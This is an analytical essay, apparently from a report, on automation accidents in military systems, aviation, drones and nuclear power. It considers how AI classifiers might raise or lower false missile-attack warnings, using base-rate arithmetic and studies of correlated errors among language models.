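In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The cause was a rounding error in the Patriot's timekeeping. Its clock counted tenths of a second, and a binary computer cannot store one-tenth exactly, just as decimals cannot express one-third exactly. Each tick was short by about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours of operation, or 3.6 million ticks, the clock was about a third of a second slow. A Scud travels more than 500 meters in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place.

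Technical specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction. According to *Machine Failing*, they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The failure did not involve an unforeseen interaction between parts. A routine restart would have helped, but less automation would not have, because nobody could aim an interceptor at a Scud by hand.

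By the Iraq War of 2003, the Army had upgraded the Patriot to engage targets automatically, and the system now mistakenly targeted friendly aircraft. On March 23 a battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. About a week after that, a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

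Ding counts these three incidents as 25% of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. That figure is high but uncertain. The Patriot did not fire in the F-16 case, and excluding it lowers the share to about 17%. Even with all three counted, the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for the long-run share runs from about 5% to 57%.

The share of targets that are friendly also depends on how many enemies there are to shoot at. Suppose 20,000 friendly flights pass within range, crews wrongly fire on one in 10,000, and they also fire at ten enemy missiles. Two of their 12 targets are then friendly, or 17%. If the enemy launches 100 missiles, the share falls to 2%, though the crews are no better at telling friend from foe. Similarly, in a year without a nuclear attack, all attack warnings are false, however good the warning system is. Friendly fire caused 24% of American combat deaths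 in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* says this share was high partly because total losses were very low.

People already knew about most of the Patriot's weaknesses. The equipment that identified friendly aircraft by their radio signals had performed badly in training exercises, and a Defense Science Board task force wrote in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" why nobody had fixed the problem. Testers had also found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles that home in on radars, but nobody corrected this or taught crews about it. Ding accepts, however, that the F/A-18 case was hard to predict and fits normal-accident theory better than his own. When several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track.

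The task force wanted operators to have more control over firing. Ding doubts that more control would have made much difference, since the crews had little time and the identification equipment was misleading them. He is probably right about the Tornado if the crew had only the Patriot's own information. An officer who can overrule a machine needs other evidence, such as a reliable flight plan or another radar, and time to look at it. The Army's review began as a study of crew vigilance and ended by warning against blaming operators too much. It traced their difficulties to design decisions made over the previous 20 years.

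### A collision at sea and an airlift

The destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly in front of an oil tanker near Singapore on August 21, 2017, and ten sailors died in the collision. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the ship's computerized steering system to backup mode. This mode let sailors at different stations take control of the steering, and the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The controls were touch screens, with no mechanical throttles that a sailor could feel.

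Crews had recognized some of the hazards before the accident. They regularly disabled the touch screens to avoid accidental turns, and they ignored fault warnings because the displays were hard to interpret. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors specialists when it modernized the system. But the crew was also badly trained and, according to the National Transportation Safety Board, "acutely fatigued", so the accident fits the high-reliability school's account equally well.

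Mechanical throttles might have prevented the collision, and sailors "overwhelmingly" preferred them when the Navy asked afterward. But the captain had himself reduced the automation by using backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of the automatic functions, and this removed built-in safeguards. A ship with its automation turned off is not equivalent to one designed for manual control.

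Ding's contrasting case is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The US Air Force scheduled flights with a planning tool from Kessel Run, its in-house software unit, whose developers work in short cycles with their users. The airlift moved more than 120,000 people in 17 days, and the military directed 2,627 flights. The tool began to fail intermittently because the load exceeded its capacity. Guided by users in the air operations center, the developers tested changes on a separate copy of the system and made several fixes within 12 hours. An earlier program to modernize such software, whose contract Lockheed Martin won in 2006, still had little contact with users a decade later.

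The airlift is good evidence that close contact with users can speed up repairs, but weaker evidence about accidents. The operation lasted less than three weeks, and a planning error might have left a plane without aerial refueling and forced it to land elsewhere, which is much less serious than shooting down an airliner. Ding himself doubts that continuous updating without fixed requirements would be appropriate for nuclear command.

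### How much the cases can prove

All of Ding's cases are American, because he had access to American records and interviewees. More seriously, he studied only systems that had accidents and did not compare them with similar systems that didn't. Waterfall development was the normal practice. If, hypothetically, 95% of American military systems were developed this way, there would be an 86% chance that all three systems he studied were too, even if the method had no effect on safety.

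A large weapon system can have hundreds of known faults, so after an accident an investigator can often find one that resembles the cause. To show that ignoring known faults makes accidents more likely, a researcher would need to know how many ignored faults caused no harm. Aegis ships and Patriot batteries also operated for years without shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft. The development process was the same in those years, so while it may have made the accidents possible, something else determined when they happened.

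A stronger test would compare systems built by waterfall and iterative development that do similar work, and measure accidents per engagement or per friendly aircraft tracked. Until then, Ding's theory is best treated as a plausible account of how hazards enter a system before its crew sees it. It is compatible with the older theories, as he acknowledges. Poor development can produce the hidden complexity that worries Perrow, and can leave crews with equipment they cannot learn to use well.

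This theory explains automation accidents by focusing on how people develop automation rather than how much of it they use. Dhahran supports that focus, because the designers misjudged how long crews would run a computer. The Patriot incidents of 2003 support it only in part, because an upgrade that let the system engage targets automatically also made its mistakes more dangerous.

### The Gettysburg

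Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first hit its target moments after the crew ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The cruiser had the latest version of the Aegis combat system, according to the American Homefront Project (2025). Its crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group attacking the carrier's strike group that night.

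The Navy's investigation, released a year later, describes several checks that were weak at the same time. The ship's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing intermittently for weeks, as had Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew on watch did not know the identification system was not working. The ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before it fired so a helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. The crew also thought all the friendly aircraft had landed.

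People still had a chance to stop firing after the Gettysburg launched its first missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on one of the supposed missiles, and that a voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not give an order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg had also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

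Investigators put most of the blame on the cruiser's captain and called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that they concluded sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the accident. They also criticized the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The cruiser was running the strike group's air defense but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

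The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions poor joint training, backup and cohesion, but not software. Yet Navy officers told reporters that the identification problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis. The 153-page report on the Vincennes had a similar emphasis on the crew. Ding counted more than 70 references in it to the captain and none to RCA.

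This accident fits all three theories well, so it does little to show which is right. Known faults had not been repaired, the crew was poorly prepared, and several separate failures combined in a way that nobody on watch understood. For nuclear warning, the more useful lesson may be about independent checks. The Gettysburg nominally had at least four ways to recognize a friendly jet, but most were degraded that night.

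Less automation would probably not have saved the jet, because the crew needed working identification equipment. A rule requiring the crew to get confirmation from another ship when its own equipment was unreliable might have saved it, but would also have delayed the response to a real missile.

### Other friendly fire since 2024

A German warship had made the same mistake in the Red Sea before the Gettysburg did. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) reports that the warship fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 drone in February 2024. Both missed, so a count of aircraft lost would leave the incident out. The first US announcement about the Gettysburg likewise left out the near miss and mentioned only the jet the ship had shot down.

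By the time of the Gettysburg incident, the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. One known friendly-fire incident in 200 attacks gives a rough rate of 0.5%, far below the Patriot's share in 2003. But the two figures count different things, so they do not show that air defense has become safer. Many of the Houthi attacks may have involved no friendly aircraft that a ship could have mistaken for a missile.

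Friendly fire in the war with Iran is weak evidence about automation, because fighter pilots may have caused the largest losses. Three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait on March 2, 2026, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests missile batteries on the ground. But *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited people familiar with the matter who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. A later report, cited in TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026), attributed all three losses to a single jet. On December 4, 2026, another American aircraft shot down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to preliminary findings described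 in Abraham's *Iran war* (2026). American fighters had also shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994. Pilots evidently make the same error as crews using an Aegis display, but without a count of encounters nobody can say which group makes it more often.

The Kuwaiti case also shows why crews fire quickly. Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time. On March 1 one of them evaded the defenses and killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba, according to a US Army investigation reported in Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026). Kuwait's defenders shot down three friendly aircraft within about a day of that attack.

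The Navy is now changing how it updates Aegis, roughly as Ding would recommend. It sends corrections to deployed ships, and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, plans a new version every six months, according to the trade publication Military Embedded Systems. But in fiscal year 2025 the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) found continuing problems with the stability of the display and radar software, and judged one recent version unsuitable for operations because of its low reliability, according to the office's *Aegis Modernization Program*.

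Faster updates should fix known faults sooner, but each update may introduce new break-in faults. Small updates may introduce few enough of them to make the faster schedule worthwhile. To find out, the Navy would have to record how many friendly aircraft its ships misidentify before and after it speeds up updates, including aircraft that nobody fires at.

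## Accident rates in aviation, drones and nuclear power as they automated

Airlines log every flight, so analysts can calculate how many crashes occur per flight. Four generations of jets, each more automated than the last, have flown enough for analysts to compare their crash rates. If automation always made accidents more frequent, each generation should have a higher rate than the one before it.

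### Four generations of airliner

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) covers Western-built jets that carry more than 40 passengers. It counts an accident as fatal if anyone dies or is seriously injured, and it averages the rates over ten years because accidents are too rare for a single year's rate to mean much.

| Generation | In service from | What it automated | Fatal accidents per million flights |
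|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Simple autopilots | 2.45 (last average before these jets became rare) |
| 2 | 1964 | More capable autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 (last average before these jets became rare) |
| 3 | 1980 | Navigation by computer, electronic displays and warnings of approaching terrain | 0.14 (2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire, in which computers carry out the pilot's commands and keep the plane within safe limits | 0.04 (2025) |

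The accident rate fell by 98% from the first generation of airliners to the fourth, so more automation doesn't have to mean more accidents. But the figures for the first two generations come from earlier decades, and much else has improved since then. Engines became more reliable, and in the 1980s airlines began training crews to work together and communicate better. Airbus itself attributes part of the decline to regulation, training and safety culture.

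Comparing generations 3 and 4 over the same ten years removes some of these differences. The older generation's rate is still three and a half times as high, but that generation includes many old aircraft and cargo planes. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved generation 3 jets, and it isn't obvious that fly-by-wire would have prevented any of them. One jet collided with an Army helicopter, another veered off a runway, and the third lost an engine from its wing. The last two were cargo planes more than 30 years old.

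Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) shows a much smaller gap in the rates for individual models. The original Airbus A320 family, the first with fly-by-wire, has had 0.07 fatal hull losses (accidents that destroyed the plane and killed someone) per million departures, compared with 0.08 for the Boeing 737 Next Generation, a generation 3 jet. These lifetime rates put the A320 at a disadvantage because it entered service about a decade earlier, when flying was more dangerous. Even so, fly-by-wire probably explains only part of the difference between the generations.

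The types of accident are better evidence that automation helped. Generation 3 introduced equipment to stop crews from flying a working plane into the ground, and the rate of such fatal crashes was 87% lower than in generation 2. Over the past 20 years, the industry's rate of these crashes fell by 94%, while the share of flights without the equipment fell by 97%, from 32% to 1%, so the spread of the equipment could account for nearly all of the improvement. In generation 4, computers limit maneuvers that could make the plane stall or go out of control, and the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control is 91% lower than in generation 3. General improvements in training or regulation would not so neatly reduce the type of accident that each new device was designed to prevent.

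Airbus has a commercial interest in this comparison. Its own planes made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025, and it classes Boeing's much newer 737 MAX as generation 3. It also leaves out the June 2025 crash of an Air India Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. If generation 4 planes made about 150 million flights in the decade, adding the 787 crash and the two fatal MAX crashes would raise the generation 4 rate from 0.04 to about 0.06, which is still less than half the generation 3 rate.

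### The 737 MAX

Boeing has produced four main versions of the 737. The lifetime rate of fatal hull losses fell from 0.87 per million departures for the first version to 0.27 for the second and 0.08 for the third. It is back up to 0.27 for the fourth, the MAX.

The 737 MAX had larger engines, which could make it aerodynamically unstable in some situations. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how a single faulty sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly. Boeing rejected an indicator light for MCAS, and pilots did not know about the system. A separate alert, meant to warn them when the sensors disagreed, was not working. Boeing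 still expected pilots to cope if MCAS malfunctioned, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. Two crashes are too few by themselves to establish a higher accident rate. Boeing's figures imply that the MAX has made about 7.4 million departures. At the previous version's rate of fatal hull losses, the chance of two or more in that many flights would be about 12%. The case against MCAS rests much more on the investigations, which found that it forced both planes down.

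Both crashes happened within two years of the MAX entering service, and it had no other fatal hull loss through 2025. This looks like a severe break-in effect, similar to the early faults in warning systems. The crashes are also hard to blame on the amount of automation, because MCAS and the limits built into fly-by-wire jets both correct a pilot's handling to prevent a loss of control, yet those limits seem to have prevented crashes while MCAS caused them. MCAS was dangerous because it could act forcefully on one bad reading and the pilots who had to overrule it didn't know it was there.

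### Predators and Reapers

Crews fly the US Air Force's Predator and Reaper drones from the ground, so the drones' early accident record shows the effects of moving pilots out of the aircraft more than the effects of replacing them with software.

Early in the Predator drone's service, in the five years to fiscal year 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.0 for the U-2 spy plane and 1.6 for the A-10 attack jet. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*, object that this compares a new aircraft with mature ones. By 2005 the Predator had flown about 140,000 hours, and the A-10 more than 4 million.

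They instead compared the Reaper with crewed aircraft that had flown the same number of hours. They counted Class A mishaps, which destroy an aircraft, kill or permanently disable someone, or cost at least $2 million. Their rates are cumulative, so a bad start affects every later figure. Subtracting the earlier mishaps gives the approximate rate within each period:

| Flight hours since the aircraft was introduced | Reaper | F-16 | F-15 |
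|---|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| 100,000 to 225,000 | 2 | 15 | 7 |
| 225,000 to 506,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 506,000 to 1.14 million | 3 | 4 | 2 |

*Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours*

The early peak and later fall in accident rates are real, and crewed fighters had them too. The Reaper's rate fell sooner than theirs, probably in part because the Reaper came later. The F-16 and F-15 flew their first million hours decades before the Reaper did, and the Air Force had already made many of its drone mistakes with the Predator.

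The Reaper's rate then stopped falling. In fiscal 2017, Reapers had four Class A mishaps in 292,000 hours, or 1.4 per 100,000, according to Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018). That count was unusually low, since they averaged 7.2 such mishaps a year from fiscal 2015 to 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025). Accident rates can also rise in established fleets. Across the US military, the rate of severe aircraft accidents was 55% higher in fiscal 2024 than four years earlier, according to AP's *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025).

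Automation can't explain the Reaper's early improvement, because the Air Force did not land one automatically until August 2018 (ASDNews, *USAF Completes 1st Auto-Land Using MQ-9 Block 5*, 2018). By then the Reaper had flown well over a million hours. The Air Force Safety Center's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement* attributes the fall in drone mishaps to better pilot training and changes to the aircraft. Part of the fall may reflect a change in counting, since the Air Force raised the cost threshold for a Class A mishap from $1 million to $2 million around 2010. This would have removed some damaged drones from the count, but not destroyed ones.

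Haste probably contributed to the Predator's poor start. The Air Force acquired it as a technology demonstration and rushed it into combat, which affected the design of its control stations, manuals and first training courses. This fits Ding's argument that decisions made during procurement cause accidents years later.

Flying aircraft remotely also caused problems. In one accident that Jaussi and Hoffmann describe, a Reaper pilot was busy with a checklist for handing over control and missed the warnings that the plane was too slow and had stalled. A pilot on board might have felt the vibration or heard the airflow change. Designers don't deliberately build these cues into a cockpit, so they can easily overlook them when they move the crew off the aircraft.

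### Shared software in reactors

Nuclear power has no comparable series of accident rates for older and newer control systems. Even a clear fall in reactor incidents would not show that digital controls caused it, because operators have also changed their training and maintenance. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) say in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* that the reliability of these controls is still hard to quantify, because operating experience is limited and there is no consistent way of classifying failures.

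Digital systems worsen one known danger in nuclear reactors, the simultaneous failure of redundant safety channels. A reactor's protection system typically has several channels that separately measure conditions such as pressure and can vote to shut the reactor down. Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, explain that hardware faults shared by these channels often show up at different times, while identical software can fail in all of them at once. Suppose the same part corrodes in all four channels of a system. If it fails in one channel first, technicians have time to inspect the other three. But if all four channels run the same program, and that program mishandles an unusual reading, they can all fail at the same moment.

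Adding a fifth channel with the same software would not help. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), addresses hidden design defects through defense in depth and diversity. Diversity means doing the same job in a different way, for example with a simpler backup that doesn't share the main system's software. NRC staff recommended treating failures from such defects as possible but unlikely, according to Benner and Arndt in *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure*.

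A long run without a software failure is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. In a hypothetical example, 50 plants each run 20 identical controllers for ten years without a fault. Those 10,000 controller-years are good evidence about parts that wear out. But if the software fails only under conditions that each plant meets once in 20 years, those conditions have arisen only about 25 times. No nuclear warning system has ever faced a real attack, which is the condition that matters most.

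### What carries over to nuclear command

Automation has made flying safer where designers understood a hazard from many earlier crashes and the right response was clear. If a computer warns that a mountain is ahead, the crew should climb. A false warning usually delays them by a few minutes, so designers can make the device sensitive. Reactor designers have a similar advantage because an unnecessary shutdown costs money but is usually safe, whereas nuclear warning has no equally safe default.

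Airliners also fly often enough to expose rare faults. Generation 4 jets made about 21 million flights in 2025, so a fault that occurred once in a million flights would have appeared about 21 times that year. NORAD held about 3,500 missile display conferences in 1983. At that rate, a fault that occurred once in a million conferences would take more than 280 years to appear.

Aviation is a better guide to nuclear warning systems than to decisions about how to respond to a warning. Warning sensors and software track space launches and missile tests every day, so their operators can measure and correct errors much as airlines do. Automation could therefore plausibly reduce false warnings. Officers and presidents practice deciding how to respond to an apparent attack only in exercises, and automation does not necessarily reduce the need for training. Jaussi and Hoffmann cite the psychologist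 Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

The aviation figures also leave out deliberate attacks. Airbus excludes sabotage, terrorism and military action, and the Air Force's mishap rates exclude aircraft lost to enemy action, though militias have shot down several Reapers. The low accident rates therefore reflect how well aircraft withstand weather, wear and human error. A nuclear warning system must also withstand an adversary who may study it, jam its sensors or feed it misleading signals. An automated system that performed very well in peacetime could fail the first time someone tried to deceive it.

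Of aviation's advantages, learning from accidents is the hardest to reproduce in nuclear command. After the MAX crashes, the House committee obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records and published its findings within 18 months. By contrast, the public waited decades to learn of Odom's 1979 telephone call. Secret reviews can still lead to repairs, as they did at NORAD, but outsiders can't check whether the repairs worked or whether another country's system has the same fault.

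Even an open investigation may come too late to prevent another accident. The Boeing 737 MAX kept flying after the Lion Air crash, and a second one crashed less than five months later. Air Education and Training Command's *Road to Wings Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2020) teaches drone pilots lessons from more than ten years of Reaper accidents. Nuclear forces cannot accumulate unintended launches in the same way, so they have to learn from false warnings, tests and exercises. Small errors that officers catch early therefore need the kind of investigation that airline crashes get.

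## How AI changes the number of false warnings

AI has a good chance of reducing routine false detections, because warning sensors record many harmless events that can be used to train it. The case for AI is weaker in rare or new conditions, which caused most of the major false alarms.

Learned models have only begun to be used in this part of the chain. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes missile-warning systems as rule-based, with human operators validating what the rules detect. Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in nuclear operations brought both opportunities and risks. Their 2026 reassessment, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, finds that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.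 They note that work on cybersecurity for NC3 has continued.

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, went further and saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. This claim seems too strong if NC3 includes the warning satellites, because Northrop Grumman had already developed machine-learning software for them.

### Why AI could reduce false warnings

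The U.S. Space Force tracks more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and has about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That is about five real events a month, and a potential event to assess roughly every seven minutes. Nearly all of these false alarms are minor detections that never become warnings of attack. A Space Force team proposed training a model on operational logs to filter out the false alarms, using features such as motion, speed and altitude.

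Northrop Grumman's software does something similar for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the American early-warning satellites. Reim reports in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that it reduces false missile tracks by 80% and was planned to enter use in 2025. If it cut all 6,500 events by the same share, staff would assess one about every half hour. They would have more time for each event and would probably make fewer mistakes from fatigue.

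*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several other uses. A model could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could also look for unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor, or combine satellite and radar data with other intelligence. NORAD already has a tool called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 sensors. This data used to stay in separate systems. Better information sharing could have prevented the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, when the launch notice never reached the Russian radar crews.

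Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that faster processing could give leaders more time to weigh ambiguous information. Software can shorten the analysis, but it can't determine where a rocket will land while its engine is still burning.

Cutting false tracks by 80% would not necessarily cut false warnings of attack by 80%. Suppose ten of every 1,000 false tracks look very much like missiles. A filter could remove 80% of the other, easier cases, and so cut false tracks by 79%, without removing any of the ten that are most likely to cause a false warning.

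Past false alarms suggest where AI would help. Objects fall out of orbit regularly, so a model trained on radar tracks might well have recognized the rocket body that caused a false alarm at the Mount Hebo radar in 1979. It would have been less useful at Thule in 1960, because the radar was new and nobody had recordings of moonrise from it. Similarly, the Soviet satellites were less than a year old when sunlight caused their false alarm in 1983. In NORAD's alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, the sensors had detected no attack, so a better classifier of sensor data would have made no difference. A program with a fixed rule for comparing the displays with the sensor data could have caught both errors without AI.

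### Why AI could cause new ones

A model learns from examples, and there are none of a nuclear missile attack. Horowitz and colleagues say there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent attack. They also point out that a country preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to retaliate against an attack it fears.

Engineers have data on single launches from missile tests, space flights and conventional wars. For a mass attack they have to rely on simulations, and a model trained on them may learn their quirks. If engineers also test the model on simulated attacks, a high score will partly reflect how well it recognizes simulations. Such a model would probably have classified the exercise data that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979 as a real attack.

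Lack of data is less of a problem for harmless events, which are common, but almost all of those on record come from peacetime. A war could bring new missiles, damaged sensors, jamming and many launches at once, and a model's error rate could then be far higher than in peacetime. Horowitz and colleagues worry that good peacetime performance would lead officials to trust a system most in wartime, when they had the least evidence that it worked.

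Older software, which follows fixed rules, also fails in situations its programmers did not foresee. In 2007 eight F-22 fighters lost their navigation and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line. The fair comparison is therefore between a learned model's errors on unfamiliar inputs and those of the rules it would replace. There is little public evidence on which would do worse in missile warning.

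Vulnerability to deliberate deception is a clearer disadvantage of learned models. Horowitz and colleagues describe how an adversary can craft inputs that make a neural network give a wrong answer with high confidence, or corrupt the data used to train it. In 2019 they knew of no complete solution. But an attacker would usually want to hide missiles, which would cause a missed attack instead of a false warning. Faking missiles would be more useful to someone trying to provoke a war between two other countries, or to a state trying to cause so many false alarms that officers stop believing the warnings. Controlling what an infrared satellite detects is also harder than altering a digital image.

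Learned models are also harder to repair. After the June 1980 alarms, engineers could replace a suspect chip and redesign the test message. A neural network's error may come from the combined effect of millions of learned values, with no single faulty part to replace. Developers can retrain the network on the examples it got wrong, but this may change its answers elsewhere, and each new version could introduce break-in faults. Older systems could be hard to diagnose too, though to a lesser degree, and nobody fully explained the November 1979 alarm.

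Biased inputs can also mislead a system that works as designed. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a computer program that the KGB developed to track the balance of forces and indicate when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that fitted their leaders' belief that the United States wanted to be able to win a nuclear war by striking first. The program's results then reinforced that belief. Soviet fears of such an attack peaked in 1983, during the NATO command exercise Able Archer. A modern model could process far more reports, but it would have the same problem if the people supplying them had already decided what they meant.

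### Why most warnings would still be false

Even a very accurate classifier would produce mostly false attack warnings, because real attacks are rare. In an invented example, a warning system assesses 1,500 ambiguous events a year and wrongly classifies 0.1% of the harmless ones as attacks. The chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and the system detects 99% of attacks. It would produce about 1,500 false warnings for every correct one.

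false attack calls per year = 1,500 × 0.001 = 1.5

true attack calls per year = 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099

chance that a given call is real = 0.00099 / (1.5 + 0.00099) ≈ 0.07%

Only about one in 1,500 of the system's attack warnings would be real, even though it correctly identifies 99.9% of harmless events and 99% of attacks. An officer who saw only those accuracy figures could easily conclude that a warning was almost certainly true.

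A classifier with a tenth of the error rate would make 0.15 false calls a year, or about one every seven years. That is a large gain in safety, because people would have fewer false calls to catch. But the chance that a given call was real would still be only about 0.7%. For half of the calls to be real, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 1.5 million.

The result also depends on the political situation. If the chance of an attack during the year rose to 1 in 10, about 6% of the original system's calls and 40% of the improved system's would be real, so a warning would deserve much more attention. This calculation assumes that the classifier makes no more errors in a crisis than in peacetime, which is doubtful.

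The number of events that sensors detect could also grow. The Space Force expects additional satellites and world events to increase the number of tracks, both real and false. If the sensors picked up five times as many harmless events, a filter that cut the share reaching operators by 80% would leave the number reaching them unchanged, instead of five times as high.

Governments may also use a better classifier to catch more attacks rather than to reduce false warnings, by lowering the threshold for a warning. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry more about missing a disarming attack than about a false warning, and that China is investing in AI partly for this reason. Such a country might lower the threshold until it had as many false warnings as before. AI's effect on the false-warning rate therefore depends partly on how secure a government feels.

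### When two sensors share an error

The usual protection against a false call is confirmation by a second kind of sensor, known as dual phenomenology. In the example, suppose that a satellite and a radar both assess the same 1,500 events. Each has an error rate of 0.1%, and their errors are independent. Both would wrongly report an attack on the same event 0.0015 times a year:

1,500 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0015

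Now suppose that 5% of the errors are shared, so that whatever misleads one sensor's system also misleads the other. False agreement would then occur 0.075 times a year, or 50 times as often:

1,500 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.075

This leaves out the few remaining coincidences, which would add less than 2%. The table also gives the chance that a joint warning is real, assuming, as before, that the yearly probability of an attack is 1 in 1,000 and that each sensor detects 99% of attacks.

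| Arrangement | False agreements per year | Average time between them | Chance that a joint warning is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fully independent | 0.0015 | 670 years | 40% |
| 5% of errors shared | 0.075 | 13 years | 1.3% |
| 5% shared, but each error rate ten times lower | 0.0075 | 130 years | 12% |
| All errors shared | 1.5 | 8 months | 0.07% |

*Invented figures*

The third arrangement is the most relevant to AI. It shows that a government could improve both of its sensors and still make its warning system worse. Its classifiers are ten times as accurate as those of the independent pair, yet the two sensors falsely agree five times as often. At that accuracy, designers would have to keep shared errors below about 1% to match the less accurate independent pair.

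If a single model reads both sensors, a flaw in how it handles time or position could distort both inputs. The model might also have learned to treat a faint radar echo as a missile whenever the satellite reports heat nearby, though a separate radar program would have dismissed the echo. The officer may then see two confirmations on the screen that seem independent but both come from the same model's judgment.

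Combining the data can still be worthwhile, because a model that reads two weak signals together can detect launches that neither sensor would reveal alone. The danger is in also treating the combined result as an independent check. Engineers can avoid this by keeping a separate assessment from each sensor, made by software that has no access to the other sensor's data.

However, using separate models would not guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. In one set of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. This suggests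 that buying the two best models is not a reliable way to avoid shared errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about real events. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. That figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro measured an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, without sharing any particular flaw.

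*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that even models built independently will tend to fail on the same questions, because some questions are hard for everyone. Estimates of "excess" agreement therefore depend on how researchers allow for difficulty. This matters for explaining why models agree, but it matters less for nuclear warning. If an odd reflection is hard for any model to classify and fools two of them, the officers still receive two false reports.

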